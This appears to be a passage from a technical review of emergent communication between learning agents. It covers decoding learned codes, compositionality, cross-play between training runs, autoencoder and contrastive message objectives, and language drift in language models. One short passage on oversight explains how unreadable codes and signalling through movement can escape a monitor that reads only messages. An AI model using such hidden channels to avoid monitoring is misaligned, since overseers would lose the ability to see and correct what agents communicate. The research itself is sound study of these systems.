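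Critics of learned protocols complain that outsiders can't tell what the messages mean, that new partners can't use them, and that the code doesn't extend to new combinations of familiar meanings. These problems can occur separately. For example, someone with a record of what a speaker saw and sent could easily write a dictionary for a five-symbol code, but an agent from another training run would still fail to communicate with that code.

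### What an outsider can recover

Messages are hard to interpret when they don't match the categories people use. In one common game, the speaker sees two photographs and sends a symbol to tell the listener which one to pick. In a 2018 experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, Bouchacourt and Baroni took agents trained on photographs of objects from about 500 categories and tested them on images of random noise. The agents did nearly as well as with photographs, so their symbols probably compared shallow visual properties rather than naming objects such as dogs or cars. Comparing the brightness of two images might take as few as two symbols.

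Chauhan and Bera examined the four-symbol codes that a flying robot used to direct a ground vehicle. The symbols carried about as much information about the sector containing the goal as about the direction the vehicle had to steer, plus a little about distance and elapsed time. A decoder trained to predict the sector from the symbol was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always predicting the most common sector. On codes from other training runs, its accuracy fell to 27.1%.

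Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used a similar method on their foraging agents. Simple classifiers trained on 3,500 message sequences predicted the items' positions and scores better than chance. In a second version of the game, agents had to collect items in the order in which they had appeared, and could exchange messages only from neighboring cells. There, the classifiers could also predict when an item had appeared, so the messages carried information about past events. But such classifiers need correct labels for training, and they can detect only the properties that a researcher thinks to test.

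Translating whole messages into English is more ambitious. Earlier attempts learned from pairs of agent messages and human sentences about the same game or image. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) removed the need for such pairs in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They trained agents to pick a target photograph out of ten using six-symbol messages, then collected these messages and a separate set of English image captions. A translation model already trained on English learned to translate in both directions, partly by checking whether translating a text and then translating it back restored the original.

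The translations usually captured an image's main subject but sometimes included details that weren't in the picture, such as a mouse. Levy and colleagues scored how well each text fitted its image with CLIP, a model that compares text with images. The best set of translations scored 0.19, a little over a quarter of the way from the 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages to the 0.29 for real captions. On BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of human captions from 0 to 100, translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 depending on the game, compared with 0.07 for the untrained agents. A real caption of a different image would have been a harder baseline, because captions share many stock phrases. Translation scores for the same images did not correlate across random seeds, as one would expect if each run had developed its own code.

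### Codes that don't extend to new combinations

In a compositional code, messages combine reusable parts, such as one symbol for "blue" and another for "square". A speaker with such a code can describe a blue square the first time it sees one.

Only a tiny fraction of the codes that solve a task are compositional, with each symbol describing one attribute. Suppose a speaker has to name a colour and a shape, each with four possible values, using two symbols from an alphabet of four. The 16 combinations can be matched to the 16 possible messages in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of these codes, or about one in 18 billion, use one symbol for colour and the other for shape. All 21 trillion earn full reward if every combination appears in training, although networks don't choose among them at random.

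*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) shows how agents use this freedom in a question-and-answer game. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The questioner has to name two of these attributes, and only the questioner knows which two. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. The agents train with REINFORCE on a shared reward of +1 for a correct guess and −10 otherwise. Kottur and colleagues held out a fifth of the objects for testing.

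The agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects in every setting. With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, it described a red, filled triangle as 14 then 31, or as 40 then 1. On the held-out objects, for which they had no agreed pairs, the agents got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary to three symbols for the questioner, one for each attribute, and 12 for the answerer, one for each value, but the agents still did not use the symbols that way. The questioner used its first symbol to identify the pair of attributes, and the answerer replied with two symbols, the second of which meant nothing without the first. A compositional code appeared only when the answerer's vocabulary was cut to four symbols and its memory was erased between rounds. Because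 the answerer could no longer tell the rounds apart, each question had to mean the same thing in every round. The questioner then asked for one attribute at a time, and accuracy on the held-out objects rose to 74.4%. The restrictions did not reduce training reward, but the test accuracy is a rough estimate because only about 13 objects were held out.

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, trace part of the problem to the way speaker and listener adapt to each other. In their game, the speaker sees an object x and sends a message m, and the listener assigns each possible object a probability ρ(x | m). Both agents minimise the average of −log ρ(x | m). Let ρ* be the best possible listener for the current speaker. Then −log ρ = −log ρ* + log(ρ*/ρ), and averaging gives

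L = H(X | M) + E[ KL( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ) ]

The first term is the information loss, the uncertainty about the object that would remain even for a listener who knew the code perfectly. The second is the co-adaptation loss, which measures how far the actual listener is from that ideal. Suppose there are two equally likely objects, the speaker sends the right symbol 90% of the time, and the listener assigns a probability of 0.8 to the object that the symbol indicates. The total loss is 0.362, of which 0.325 is information loss and 0.037 is co-adaptation loss. The information loss pushes the speaker to be unambiguous, whatever code it uses, while the co-adaptation loss pushes it towards whatever its present listener understands, including that listener's quirks.

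Rita and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that had ten possible values. The information loss fell almost to zero on both training and test objects, so the messages distinguished new objects well. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on test objects. The listener had overfitted, and the speaker was adapting to it. But dropping the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss made generalisation 15 points worse, so the speaker benefits from adapting to the listener.

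The most effective remedy was to train a new listener from scratch after every speaker update, stopping when it no longer improved on a separate set of objects. The next table compares this with ordinary training and with ways of limiting overfitting that take less compute. Topographic similarity, a common measure of compositionality, is the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ.

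| Listener | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously with the speaker | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| With weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| With weight decay, without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Restarted and stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |

The accuracy figures come from a fresh listener trained on the finished speaker's messages, so the low score in the first row reflects the code itself and not only the overfitted listener. Restarting takes more computation because a new listener has to learn the code after each update. Rita and colleagues trained their listeners on correct answers instead of reward. They derive a similar split for games scored by reward, but their main experiments don't test how badly a listener trained on reward overfits.

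Generalisation doesn't always require a compositional code. Restarting the listener also helped in games with photographs, raising accuracy from 0.39 to 0.69 when agents trained on 1% of a set of celebrity portraits. However, the gains in these games did not come with higher topographic similarity. Lazaridou and Baroni cite several earlier studies in which agents handled new combinations without a compositional code.

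### Playing with strangers

The usual test of whether new partners can use a code is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. Chauhan and Bera tested all 600 ordered pairs from 25 runs of the flying-robot task. Success fell from 98.0% with an agent's own partner to 14.4% with a partner from another run, well below the 24% of the best hand-written strategy that uses no messages.

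If the codes had differed only in their labels, one of the 24 ways of matching up four symbols would have restored the lost success. The best relabelling recovered only 17% of it, and a control that used shuffled data recovered 9%. Chauhan and Bera estimate that at least 77% of the loss remained unrecovered. The codes therefore differ in more than their labels, presumably because each one divides up situations differently. Letting the relabelling change with the context did slightly worse, but this was a weak test because most episodes ended before the later contexts arose, leaving almost no data for them.

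Even agents trained together may not share a code. In the foraging game, where each agent both sends and receives, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired trained agents with exact copies of themselves. The table shows the results and the language similarity, which is how often two agents send the same symbol in the same situation.

| Training | Language similarity | Success with a training partner | Success with own copy |
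|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.215 | 0.987 | 0.065 |
| Two agents, who also play with their own copies | 0.598 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Three agents | 0.527 | 0.977 | 0.944 |

The first pair used two codes, one in each direction. Each agent had learned to read its partner's messages, but training didn't require it to use the same code in its own. An agent that plays with a copy of itself has to understand its own messages. Adding a third agent has a similar effect because each agent then has to understand two partners and be understood by both, which is easier with one common code. Graesser, Cho and Kiela had already found that adding a third agent was enough to produce a common code. Either change lowered the foraging agents' success rate with their partners by only one or two percentage points.

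A shared code can also spread between agents that never meet. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each only with its two neighbors. When the agents also played with their own copies (self-play), language similarity and success fell gradually with distance around the ring, much as happens with regional dialects. Without self-play, an agent's messages could resemble a distant agent's more than its neighbor's. Larger, fully connected groups tended to have higher topographic similarity, up to a point. The highest value came from two agents that also used self-play, but Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a code may be overfitted to one partner.

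Cope and Schoots trained agents to learn a new code during each game instead of storing one in their weights. Their game has three meanings and five symbols. A teacher and a student first see each meaning together, and the teacher assigns it a symbol. Then only the teacher sees one of the meanings and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the meaning. Ordinary agents ignored the demonstrations and relied on a fixed code. They played perfectly with themselves but scored 0.39 with unfamiliar partners, where guessing would give 0.33.

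Channel permutation fixes this by randomly shuffling the five symbols once at the start of every training game. A student that has memorised a code can then only guess, so it has to learn from the demonstrations. Success with strangers rose to 0.96. Message mutation replaces individual symbols at random during a game, and the teacher has to keep track of the changes. Success with strangers was 0.98 when each symbol had a 0.3 probability of being replaced. It was only 0.49 when every symbol was replaced, because the teacher no longer learned to choose distinct symbols itself.

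Both methods make training harder. Training converged after about 130 epochs with four of the symbols permuted and about 150 with all five permuted. Mutation needed extra loss terms that identify the demonstration phase. Agents also have to spend part of every game teaching while both can see the same thing, which a real task may not allow. Cope and Schoots used a differentiable channel and trained on correct answers, so they did not test whether an actor-critic team would learn to teach from reward alone.

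Language models can run into the same problem without any joint training. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), different models separately devised incompatible signalling conventions. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, planned to send "square" if the correct lever was the same as last time and "circle" if it had changed. This rule is reasonable but useless with a partner that expects a different one. People often solve this problem by agreeing on a convention beforehand. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) did the same for language models that write their policies as programs, giving them a plain-language description of the conventions human players use in the card game Hanabi. These agents outperformed the baselines when playing with an unfamiliar bot.

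### Discrete symbols and noise

Designers can also restrict the channel to try to make the code more readable. Li and colleagues compared discrete and continuous messages in three tasks. Agents using continuous messages scored highest in a lever-pulling game. In predator–prey, continuous messages and 32-bit strings tied for best. In a task where walking robots carry a package, single symbols from a small vocabulary worked about as well as continuous messages. How much discrete messages reduce performance therefore depends on the task. They also don't guarantee a readable code, since 32-bit strings allow more than four billion different messages, far more than anyone could learn.

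Noise has a different benefit. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, a speaker describes an image in ten symbols and a listener picks it from a set of candidates. For some pairs, each symbol had a 50% chance of being hidden during training. The table shows their accuracy with 4,096 candidates at test time.

| Candidates in training | Noise in training | Accuracy, nothing hidden | Accuracy, symbols hidden half the time |
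|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 16 | Yes | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | No | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Adding noise during training made the code far more robust. It didn't reduce accuracy on a clean channel when agents trained with 1,024 candidates, but it reduced it by 12 points when they trained with only 16. The agents coped with noise by sending redundant information, so a listener could still use a partial message. But noise that hides every symbol equally often gives agents no reason to prefer one labelling over another, so it doesn't help separately trained pairs agree on one.

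### When an unreadable code matters

One reply to these complaints is that a team that trains and works together and never takes on new members doesn't need a code that outsiders can read. People don't usually require every layer of a neural network to be readable, and making messages readable may waste bandwidth. Chauhan and Bera prove that, under certain assumptions, the best message on a narrow channel depends on what matters for the receiver's choice of action, not on everything the sender sees. In a small example, a code designed to reproduce the state as accurately as possible lost 47% of the value of communicating, though that figure is specific to the example.

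This argument is good for a closed team that performs well, but an unreadable code isn't necessarily an efficient one. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2019 study by Chaabouni and colleagues in which agents used their longest messages for the most frequent inputs, the opposite of the pattern in human languages. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and training did not penalise length.

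Readability matters when people have to repair the team. If a robot drives to the wrong place, an engineer needs to know whether the speaker reported the wrong location or the listener misread a correct report. Swapping messages can show that the listener reacts to them, but the engineer still has to work out what each one meant. An engineer who wants to replace a single agent also faces the cross-play problem and may have to retrain the whole team.

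Mixed teams of people and machines need a code that both can use. Li and colleagues gave a person a chart that grouped a predator's past observations and showed which of 16 messages the trained agent had sent for each group. In a test of only 20 episodes, the person used the chart to choose messages for one predator and did slightly worse than the agent but better than random selection. So a person can use a small discrete code without understanding it, but every new training run would need a new chart. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues for natural language because learned protocols are specific to a task and the agents that trained on it. Starting from English avoids much of this problem, although further training on reward can shift words from their usual meanings.

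Oversight is the most demanding case because a monitor has to understand messages that nobody anticipated. A decoder trained on known categories can miss anything outside them, and it may stop working if the agents continue to train. Agents can also get information from each other's movements, which a monitor that reads only messages would miss. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues removed the channel from the foraging game and tested agents on items that both had high scores, agents that could see each other succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that couldn't.

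## Do separately trained messages work better?

Agents that learn their messages from task reward alone often never start to communicate. Separate training gives the speaker a different objective, so it can make progress even while every listener ignores its messages. The listeners then only have to learn to read messages that already carry information.

Researchers have tried three main kinds of objective. The speaker can learn to send messages that would let a decoder reconstruct what the speaker observed. It can learn contrastively, so that its messages are similar in related situations and different in unrelated ones. Or it can learn a code derived from a policy or critic that receives every agent's observations. Training on any of these objectives can run alongside policy training or finish before it starts. If it finishes first, the designer may freeze the message module.

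### The autoencoder study

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, ran the most direct comparison. Their agents learn independently with the actor-critic algorithm A3C and share neither parameters nor gradients. Each agent converts an image of its surroundings into 128 features, φ(o). An encoder compresses the features into a ten-bit message m, and a decoder tries to recover them from m alone. The message module learns from the reconstruction loss

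L_rec = ‖φ(o) − decoder(m)‖²

with a straight-through estimator for the bits. The other agents receive m one step later, and ordinary policy and value losses train them to act on it.

The study uses three games. In the CIFAR game, two agents each see a photograph from one of ten classes and have five steps to communicate before each names the other's class. Guessing scores about 0.1 and a perfect pair scores 1. In RedBlueDoors, two agents score 1 if they open the red door before the blue one, and 0 otherwise. In FindGoal, three agents search a grid for a goal, and the score is the number of steps until the last one arrives. Only the CIFAR game strictly requires communication. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

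| Messages | CIFAR: reward | RedBlueDoors: reward | FindGoal: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Trained on reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Trained on reward, with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |
| Policy's hidden vector, reduced to ten bits | 0.129 | 0.714 | 160.0 |
| Policy's hidden vector, in full | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |

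Messages trained on reward alone gave no clear benefit in any game. The losses that Eccles and colleagues proposed helped a lot in the doors game but little in the others. Autoencoder messages did best in every game, although even the pairs of agents using them named most photographs wrongly. Ten bits are more than enough to name one of ten classes, so the channel's width did not cause these errors.

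In the last two rows, each agent sends the final hidden layer of its policy network, which is trained on the agent's own reward. The full vector did almost as well as the autoencoder, so an agent with a wide channel can send whatever it uses to choose its own actions. Reducing the vector to ten bits lost most of the benefit in two of the three games, so the autoencoder's main advantage seems to be compression.

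Lin and colleagues also tested whether reward could improve the autoencoder's messages. They added a message policy that took the autoencoder's code as input and learned from reward what to send. The combination did worse than the plain autoencoder in the CIFAR game and RedBlueDoors, and about equally well in FindGoal. They suggest that the rewards for messages correlate poorly with what the speaker sees, which adds to the noise and produces gradients that conflict with those training the action policy. They also suggest that the extra policy brings back the joint exploration problem.

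Two further attempts help distinguish these explanations. Training for up to a million iterations didn't help, although the plain autoencoder had solved the doors task after about 150,000. Alternating between the objectives, with one part frozen while the other trained, didn't help either. If the only problem had been conflicting gradients on the same weights in the same update, freezing should have reduced it. Joint exploration is a better explanation, because a new message policy starts out random and scrambles a code that listeners could otherwise have read. The experiment is therefore good evidence against putting a reward-trained policy between a working code and the channel, but weaker evidence against letting reward adjust the code itself.

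Reward also influences what the plain autoencoder's messages describe, although it is never used to score them directly. An agent's speaker and listener use the same image encoder, and training minimises the reconstruction and policy losses together. With the reconstruction loss alone, the encoder could give every image the same features, which the decoder could recover perfectly but which would be useless. The policy loss discourages this because the agent needs informative features to act.

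### One bit for two facts

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents share their observations indiscriminately and may fail when they need to be selective. A small example shows the harm this can do.

Suppose a speaker sees two independent bits, x and y, and can send only one bit. The listener guesses both, and the pair earns 3 if the guess for x is right and 1 if the guess for y is right. Without a message, the pair averages 2. Sending x raises the average to 3.5, and sending y raises it to 2.5.

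Now suppose the speaker sees the bits as an image in which x fills one pixel and y fills four. An autoencoder trained on squared error has an average squared error of 0.25 for each pixel the decoder has to guess. It therefore sends y, which leaves one pixel to guess and an error of 0.25, rather than x, which leaves four pixels and an error of 1. The pair gets a third of what communication could have gained, and the listener cannot recover x however long it trains. A two-bit channel would solve the problem because both bits would fit.

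In colour-digit MNIST, which posed a similar choice, DIAL found the more valuable fact because the gradient came from the listener's task. A hybrid loss tries to get the same benefit by subtracting the reward from a weighted reconstruction error:

L = κ × error − reward

Sending x then gives κ − 3.5 and sending y gives 0.25κ − 2.5, so x is better whenever κ is below 4/3. But choosing a weight that makes the right code the best solution doesn't ensure that training finds it, because a pair that has already settled on y can get stuck there, like a pair that has settled on colour in colour-digit MNIST.

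Lin and colleagues reconstruct features instead of pixels. This reduces the problem when the speaker uses x for its own actions, because the policy loss can then make x prominent in the features. It doesn't help when only the listener needs x.

### Speakers with nothing to gain

Training messages separately helps most clearly when a speaker's own reward gives it no reason to inform others. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests its reconstruction objective, described earlier as a way to escape babbling, in two such games. In the first, one agent sees whether the correct answer is left or right and the other sees nothing. Each earns 1 for its own correct answer and loses 0.1 for a wrong one. In the second, one agent sees where a reward is buried on a four-by-four grid but earns nothing itself, while the other has to dig for it.

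In the left–right game, an informed agent and a guessing partner together earn 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 on average. Agents that treated messages as actions did no better than agents without a communication channel, while the reconstruction agents came close to the maximum of 2. Results in the buried-reward game were similar.

The reward-trained speakers failed because, under the games' rules, a speaker's reward doesn't depend on its message, so the expected score-function gradient is zero. A pathwise gradient from the listener's loss could have trained the same speaker, but none of the teams in the comparison used one. The games therefore show that a speaker's own reward can be the wrong training signal, but not whether a signal from the listener would have worked.

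A third game offers a fairer comparison. It keeps the left–right choice but rewards both agents only when both are right, so the speaker now gains by informing its partner. With this shared reward, message-as-action agents did learn to communicate, but they learned more slowly and reached a lower final reward than the reconstruction agents, whose messages were trained separately. However, the speaker had five symbols to report only one bit, so reconstruction could not waste symbols on irrelevant detail.

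### Making messages agree

A reconstruction objective trains each speaker without regard to the others, so two agents can describe the same thing in different ways. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* tackles this with a method called CACL, which treats messages from the same part of an episode as partial views of one situation. For a message m, its positives are the messages that any agent sent within five steps of it in the same episode. The loss, averaged over the positives h, is

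L = −log [ exp(m·h/η) / Σ exp(m·k/η) ], summed over all other messages k in the batch

where every message has length 1 and η is 0.1. Suppose m has a similarity of 0.9 with its one positive and 0.5 with one message from another episode. The loss is then about 0.02. If both similarities were 0.5, it would be 0.69. Training therefore pulls messages from the same situation together and pushes those from other episodes apart.

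In the two-fact example, this loss would favor whichever fact stays the same over several steps but differs between episodes, such as the location of a fixed goal. It would do so regardless of how many pixels the fact fills or how useful it is to the listener. The window matters a good deal. In a predator–prey game, CACL did poorly when only messages from the same step counted as positives.

The study compares CACL with autoencoder messages, DIAL, agents trained with Eccles and colleagues' listening loss, and agents that cannot communicate, using six random seeds. The games are Traffic Junction, a predator–prey game in which four predators must surround each prey on all sides, and a harder version of FindGoal in which agents see an area three squares wide instead of seven. CACL learned fastest and performed best by the end of training in all three games, with the autoencoder second. Its lead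 was small in Traffic Junction, where agents did well even without communicating.

The study also gave each agent the same observations and measured how similar their messages were. In a separate test, it used a classifier to predict from FindGoal messages which of five regions held the goal.

| Measure | DIAL | Listening loss | Autoencoder | CACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message similarity, predator–prey | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
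| Message similarity, FindGoal | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Message similarity, Traffic Junction | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Goal region identified | 68% | 78% | 76% | 91% |

CACL's high similarity scores are expected because it trains agents to send similar messages. The results for the goal region are more informative. DIAL scores low there, and agents sensibly choosing what to communicate can't explain the low score, because the goal's location is the information listeners need.

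Agreement within a team doesn't produce a code that agents outside the team can use. The contrastive loss depends only on the similarities between messages, so, like task reward, it doesn't favor one rotation of the code over another. In the study, existing methods did poorly with partners from outside the team.

### Codes based on what the listener would do

*RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) bases messages on the listener's choices. If two observations call for the same actions, a speaker loses little by sending the same symbol for both, so each message can be the label of a cluster of observations that make the same actions valuable.

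To form the clusters, they describe each of the speaker's observations by a vector of action values, one for every combination of the other agents' observations and the team's actions. They compare vectors by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Their theorem limits how much a team with messages can lose compared with a team whose agents all see everything:

J(full information) − J(messages) ≤ O( √ε × n × Q_max )

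Here n is the number of agents, Q_max is the length of the longest action-value vector, and ε is the average cosine distance between a vector and the centre of its cluster.

The proof compares what a listener can do with the observation to what it can do with only the label. A listener who knows only the label can choose the action with the best average value in the cluster. Its loss comes only from the part of each vector perpendicular to that average. The length of this part is the vector's length times the sine of the angle between the vector and the average, and the sine is at most √(2ε) for a vector at cosine distance ε. The factor n comes from replacing observations with messages one agent at a time, n times.

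The two-fact example shows why this is a better guide than reconstruction. If the listener's possible guesses of x and y are listed in the order 11, 10, 01, 00, their values are (4, 3, 1, 0) when both bits are 1 and (3, 4, 0, 1) when x = 1 and y = 0. Those vectors point in nearly the same direction, and grouping observations by x gives ε ≈ 0.019, compared with ε ≈ 0.191 for grouping by y. The square roots of these values differ by a factor of about three, and so do the actual losses compared with full information, which are 0.5 for x and 1.5 for y. The clustering therefore groups observations by x, regardless of how many pixels x fills.

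In Chen and colleagues' own example, the speaker has four possible observations but can send only one bit. The pair earns 38.775, less than 1% below the 39.1375 it earns with full information.

The theorem is a limited guarantee because it contains an unspecified constant and refers to the action values of the best full-information policy. The algorithm has only a critic's estimates of those values, and it trains the critic, the policies and the message modules at the same time. If the estimates are wrong about which actions are good, the clusters will be wrong too. Because the critic learns from task reward, RGMComm's messages still depend on reward, even though the policy gradient doesn't train them.

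In predator–prey and navigation tasks, RGMComm beat CommNet, MADDPG, IC3Net, TarMAC and other systems with learned messages. With a single bit it nearly matched a team whose agents saw everything, and with more than four labels it beat that team. A team with less information can't beat the best policy for agents that see everything, so the full-information team evidently hadn't learned that policy. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they describe their returns as nearly optimal.

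*DCMAC* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a guidance network on everyone's observations, and the agents' own network learns to match its value estimates. Further losses train each agent to infer from a short broadcast what a teammate needs, so that it can tailor its message to that teammate. The system uses Q-learning and did best in StarCraft battles, where observations are large. In two games with small observations, it did worse than MASIA, which shares observations more directly. Choosing what to send matters less when nearly everything fits in the message, as in the two-bit version of the example.

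### Were the comparisons fair?

In most of these studies, the researchers put more work into the separate method than into the methods they compared it with. Lin and colleagues tried several optimiser settings and then used one combination for every experiment. They say that Eccles and colleagues' losses need a lot of tuning for each task, but don't report any for their own comparison. They also didn't include a team in which gradients pass from listener to speaker, so the study compares autoencoding only with score-function learning, not with joint training in general.

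The CACL study did include DIAL, but without the shared parameters that had helped it in the 2016 games. CACL's window and loss weight come from a search on the predator–prey game. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo and Sengupta, 2022), lists a single set of learning settings for all methods, plus two that apply only to the contrastive loss. The methods compared with RGMComm also ran with its settings, on three seeds. Using the same settings for every method can still favor one of them, because a learning rate that works well for clustering may work badly for Gumbel-softmax.

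Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of separate training. In RedBlueDoors the gap between reward-trained and autoencoder messages was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and independent groups have found that agents trained on reward alone often fail to develop a protocol. The evidence is strong that separate training helps agents that learn independently and have no other support for communication. It is much weaker for teams with shared parameters, a centralised critic and a carefully tuned differentiable channel, and few of these studies included such teams.

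### Mixing the objectives

Few of the separate methods completely prevent reward from influencing the message. For example, CACL's contrastive loss trains only the message head, whose input features are shaped by the policy loss. The open question is whether reward should also train the message head directly.

The CACL study tested this more cleanly than Lin and colleagues had, by passing DIAL's gradients straight into the message head of both the contrastive and the autoencoder agents, with no extra policy in between. The mixed versions generally did worse than the originals, except in FindGoal, where they did about as well. The study suggests that the two training signals may have clashed, leaving messages that were good for neither purpose, or that training on reward had nothing left to improve.

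*SCALE-COMM* found the opposite in its own runs of FindGoal. Adding DIAL's gradients cut the average episode from about 175 steps to 140 for CACL, and from about 215 to 200 for the autoencoder. Mixing helped in one implementation and not in the other, even though the methods and the kind of game were the same, so the harm from mixing doesn't seem to be general.

SCALE-COMM's own system finished in about 120 steps. It first trains an encoder on several self-supervised objectives, including contrast between agents and prediction of later states. PPO then trains the policy, with the encoder either frozen or still training, and the weight on the self-supervised losses rises over time. But the agents don't exchange explicit messages when they act. Each policy takes its own agent's representation as input, which training has aligned with those of its teammates. The result is therefore better evidence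 for shared representations than for communication. In a warehouse task, the system made 37.2 deliveries per episode, against 35.1 to 35.3 for three general-purpose self-supervised methods, but needed about 77% more running time on average.

Adding a second objective to messages that already learn from reward has worked better than the reverse. Eccles and colleagues did this successfully in RedBlueDoors. *Context-aware Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) trains messages end to end but adds a loss that makes them predict the sender's own action values. The loss is meant to stop the channel from collapsing, and removing it hurt training in some StarCraft scenarios. The second objective may work better as an addition because it is most useful before listeners respond to messages, while a reward gradient is most useful afterwards.

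### Training in stages

That reasoning suggests training the two parts in sequence. In *TACTIC*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025) take this furthest by finishing the communication module before the agents learn to act. From recorded play, they train one network to write messages and another to combine incoming messages with the agent's own observation. A contrastive loss pulls the combined result towards a representation of the full state as seen from that agent's position. Additional losses train it to reconstruct the state and predict how the state will change. They then freeze both networks and train the agents' actions with QMIX, a value-based method.

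Freezing removes the moving target, since speakers no longer change their code and listeners start with a network that can already decode it. During pretraining, Yu and colleagues also varied how far agents could see so that the messages would work at different sight ranges. On a StarCraft map with five agents, they trained policies with sight reduced to a fifth of normal and tested them with sight five times normal. TACTIC won 41% of battles, while each of the other four methods won less than 10%. At short sight ranges, it also learned faster than the others.

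The competing methods were each trained at a single sight range, while TACTIC's message module was trained on many, with the full state as a target. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of freezing the module from the effect of broader training. A jointly trained team with random sight ranges would have been a better comparison. Pretraining did not need skilled play, since recordings of agents acting at random worked almost as well as recordings from early QMIX training.

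A frozen module also can't correct a bad choice. If pretraining had settled on y in the two-fact example, the pair would stay at 2.5 however long the policy trained.

A milder schedule delays only the decision whether to send. Li and Zhang's agents first broadcast a short description of their situation, and teammates may then reply with a longer message written for that agent. Gates on the replies stay untrained early on, so that they can't close before the messages become useful. In the particle games, which simulate simple moving agents, gate training starts at step 8,000,000 and then alternates with training of everything else. Each gate learns from a label computed with the central value function:

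label = 1 if Q(with the message) − Q(without it) > T, otherwise 0

where T is a threshold, set to zero in these games. The gates blocked 36% of replies in predator–prey and 26% in navigation, and the full system beat all its rivals there. Li and Zhang tuned the rival methods as well as their own in these games. The share of blocked replies varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 percentage points, and they concede that gate training may be unstable. Waiting prevents early closure, but the labels still depend on an imperfect critic.

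*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with separate stages and finishes with joint training. Its agents have no message channel and must signal through actions that barely affect the game, such as hints in the card game Hanabi. In one version, agents first use RGMComm to learn what to communicate over an ordinary channel. A fixed mapping then turns each message into an action, and a final stage trains the messages and the policy together under the real rules.

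The framework averaged 24.91 out of 25 in Hanabi, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm. Part of the gain came from the mapping, which the designers supplied and every agent knew in advance. One form of the mapping comes from hat-guessing puzzles and lets an agent inform several teammates with a single action. Chauhan and Bera's robot arms also benefited from a supplied starting point, a listener that already understood a hand-written code. In both cases, the agents could improve or keep a protocol through joint training because they didn't have to invent one from nothing.

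## What happens when language models are trained to talk to each other?

Language models already share a language, whereas networks that start from random weights have to develop a code before reward can improve it. In the one-bit game, a pretrained speaker can write that the bit is 1, and a pretrained listener can act on that sentence in the first round. Training therefore starts far from the near-silent state that holds small networks back.

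Pretraining also makes the search for useful messages manageable. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴³ possible ten-token messages. A speaker that chose tokens at random would almost never produce a useful one, whereas a pretrained speaker puts most of its probability on sensible sentences. The score-function update works as it does for a single symbol, because a message's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

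The task reward still doesn't depend on which word carries which meaning, so two models could gradually swap "left" and "right" without losing any reward. The main risk for these teams is therefore that their messages start out readable but drift away from ordinary usage during training.

### Language drift

Researchers call this pull language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue agents that slowly lose the grammar and meaning of human language once training rewards only the task. The clearest early measurements come from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), in which a speaker translates a French image caption into English and a listener translates that English into German. The English is not scored during training. Instead, the speaker's reward is the log-probability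 that the listener assigns to the correct German caption, so the speaker's loss is the combined loss without the action term. The listener trains on the correct German.

Both agents start as working translators. The table gives their BLEU scores against human translations.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
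| Speaker and listener | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with language-model and image rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

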